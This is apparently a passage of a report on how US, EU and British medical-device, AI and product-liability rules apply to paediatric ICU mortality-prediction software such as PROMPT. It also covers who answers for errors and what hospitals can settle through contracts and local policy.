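In American law, decision-support software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from monitoring equipment, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and it must let that professional independently review the basis of its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation is in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

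In one example, the FDA counts software as a device if it predicts in-hospital mortality from near real-time physiological measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation of care. This describes a dynamic PICU mortality model almost exactly. Another example is software that uses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate from the patient's record to warn of deterioration. PROMPT, which uses hourly vital signs, would be close to both examples.

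| Use of the score | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Dynamic score that sets off review alarms | Device |
| Dynamic score read only on the ward round | Probably a device, because repeated measurements count as a pattern |
| Static score from single admission readings, for a planned talk about prognosis | Uncertain |
| PIM3 for comparing units | Probably outside the device rules, because it guides no child's care |

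Only the first row follows directly from an example. The third row most closely resembles software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA does not intend to regulate that software actively if a professional reviews the output and uses it for planning.

The 2026 revision relaxed the treatment of risk scores. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the guidance gives several examples of risk scores against which FDA will not enforce device rules, but it does not make scoring permissible in every case. The time limit still matters. FDA will not enforce these rules against certain software that predicts future heart attacks or strokes, unless it predicts one in the next 24 hours.

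In a town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff explained that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion. Their reason is automation bias, since a clinician in a hurry has too little time to consider other information. Even a clear explanation display therefore doesn't exempt an urgent alarm.

The four criteria are the same for children and adults. In FDA's examples, software that qualifies under the fourth identifies the intended patients and the inputs, describes in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm, and indicates missing data. A PICU should demand the same information about a regulated product, and ask in particular how many children of each age the developers tested it on.

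### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Its Rule 11 puts such software in at least class IIa, in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes. A mortality score that influences treatment in a PICU would probably fall into class IIb or III. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can use an exemption, but it must still meet the general safety requirements and justify why no product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

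The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent assessment. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and allow human oversight. They must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18. Hospitals must assign trained people to human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The medical device rules already apply.

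In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These rules have often allowed software into the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, and the MHRA has been revising them. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, NHS safety standards also require the hospital to keep a record of hazards and have a qualified clinician approve the safety case. None of these British rules sets a separate test for children's software, so the manufacturer's stated patient group matters a great deal. British and European rules are both changing, so a unit should confirm a product's class with the regulator before signing a contract.

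### Who answers for an error

Regulation determines what a developer may sell, but not whether anyone owes compensation after a child is harmed. That depends on the country and on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to answer |
|---|---|
| A doctor acted on a score already marked invalid | The doctor, and usually the hospital as employer |
| The hospital skipped local testing, changed the threshold without a new test or ignored error reports | The hospital |
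| The software miscalculated, or the developer hid a known weakness | The developer |
| The hospital built the faulty model itself | The hospital, in both roles |
| The data were correct, staff acted reasonably and the child died despite a low score | Possibly nobody, since a 2% risk sometimes comes true |

Courts have decided few cases about AI advice at the bedside, and it remains unclear whether a doctor who ignores a correct flag is negligent. Negligence usually depends on what a reasonable clinician would have done at the time. When five flags in six are false, ignoring one after examining the child may be reasonable, but ignoring one without an examination is harder to defend. It is also unclear how far a doctor who followed a wrong score can rely on the hospital's approval of the score.

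European law is becoming clearer about developers' liability. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A mortality score affects a patient through a clinician's decision, so the developer will probably argue that the decision, rather than the score, caused the harm.

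The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) advises in *Artificial intelligence* that trained professionals should hold ultimate responsibility in all cases. It also wants robust criteria for reusing adult tools in children, and clear explanations of the factors behind a decision. A panel of 22 intensive care and AI experts led by Cecconi (2025) favours shared accountability. Clinicians would learn to appraise the tools, developers would be responsible for transparency and safety, and regulators would enforce monitoring after release. The panel also wants hospitals to set up AI committees. It reached its recommendations through discussion, without a vote or formal grading of the evidence.

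The college's rule rightly holds doctors responsible for their decisions, since a doctor who stops a ventilator can't pass that choice to a computer. The rule works less well for hidden faults. A night doctor has no way to discover that a software update changed the units of a blood test two days earlier, and holding that doctor responsible would not make the next update safer. The hospital and the developer should be responsible for such faults because they can prevent them.

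A unit can settle much of this by contract and local policy before release. The contract should require the developer to give notice of every update, supply logs after an incident, and state which children the model has not been tested on. The policy should name who is responsible for the score, who responds to flags on each shift, and who may switch it off. It should also tell staff how the hospital will use their recorded estimates. These records help the unit find errors, but lawyers may ask for them after a death. Staff who fear being blamed for honestly estimating a 10% risk of death may stop recording their estimates.
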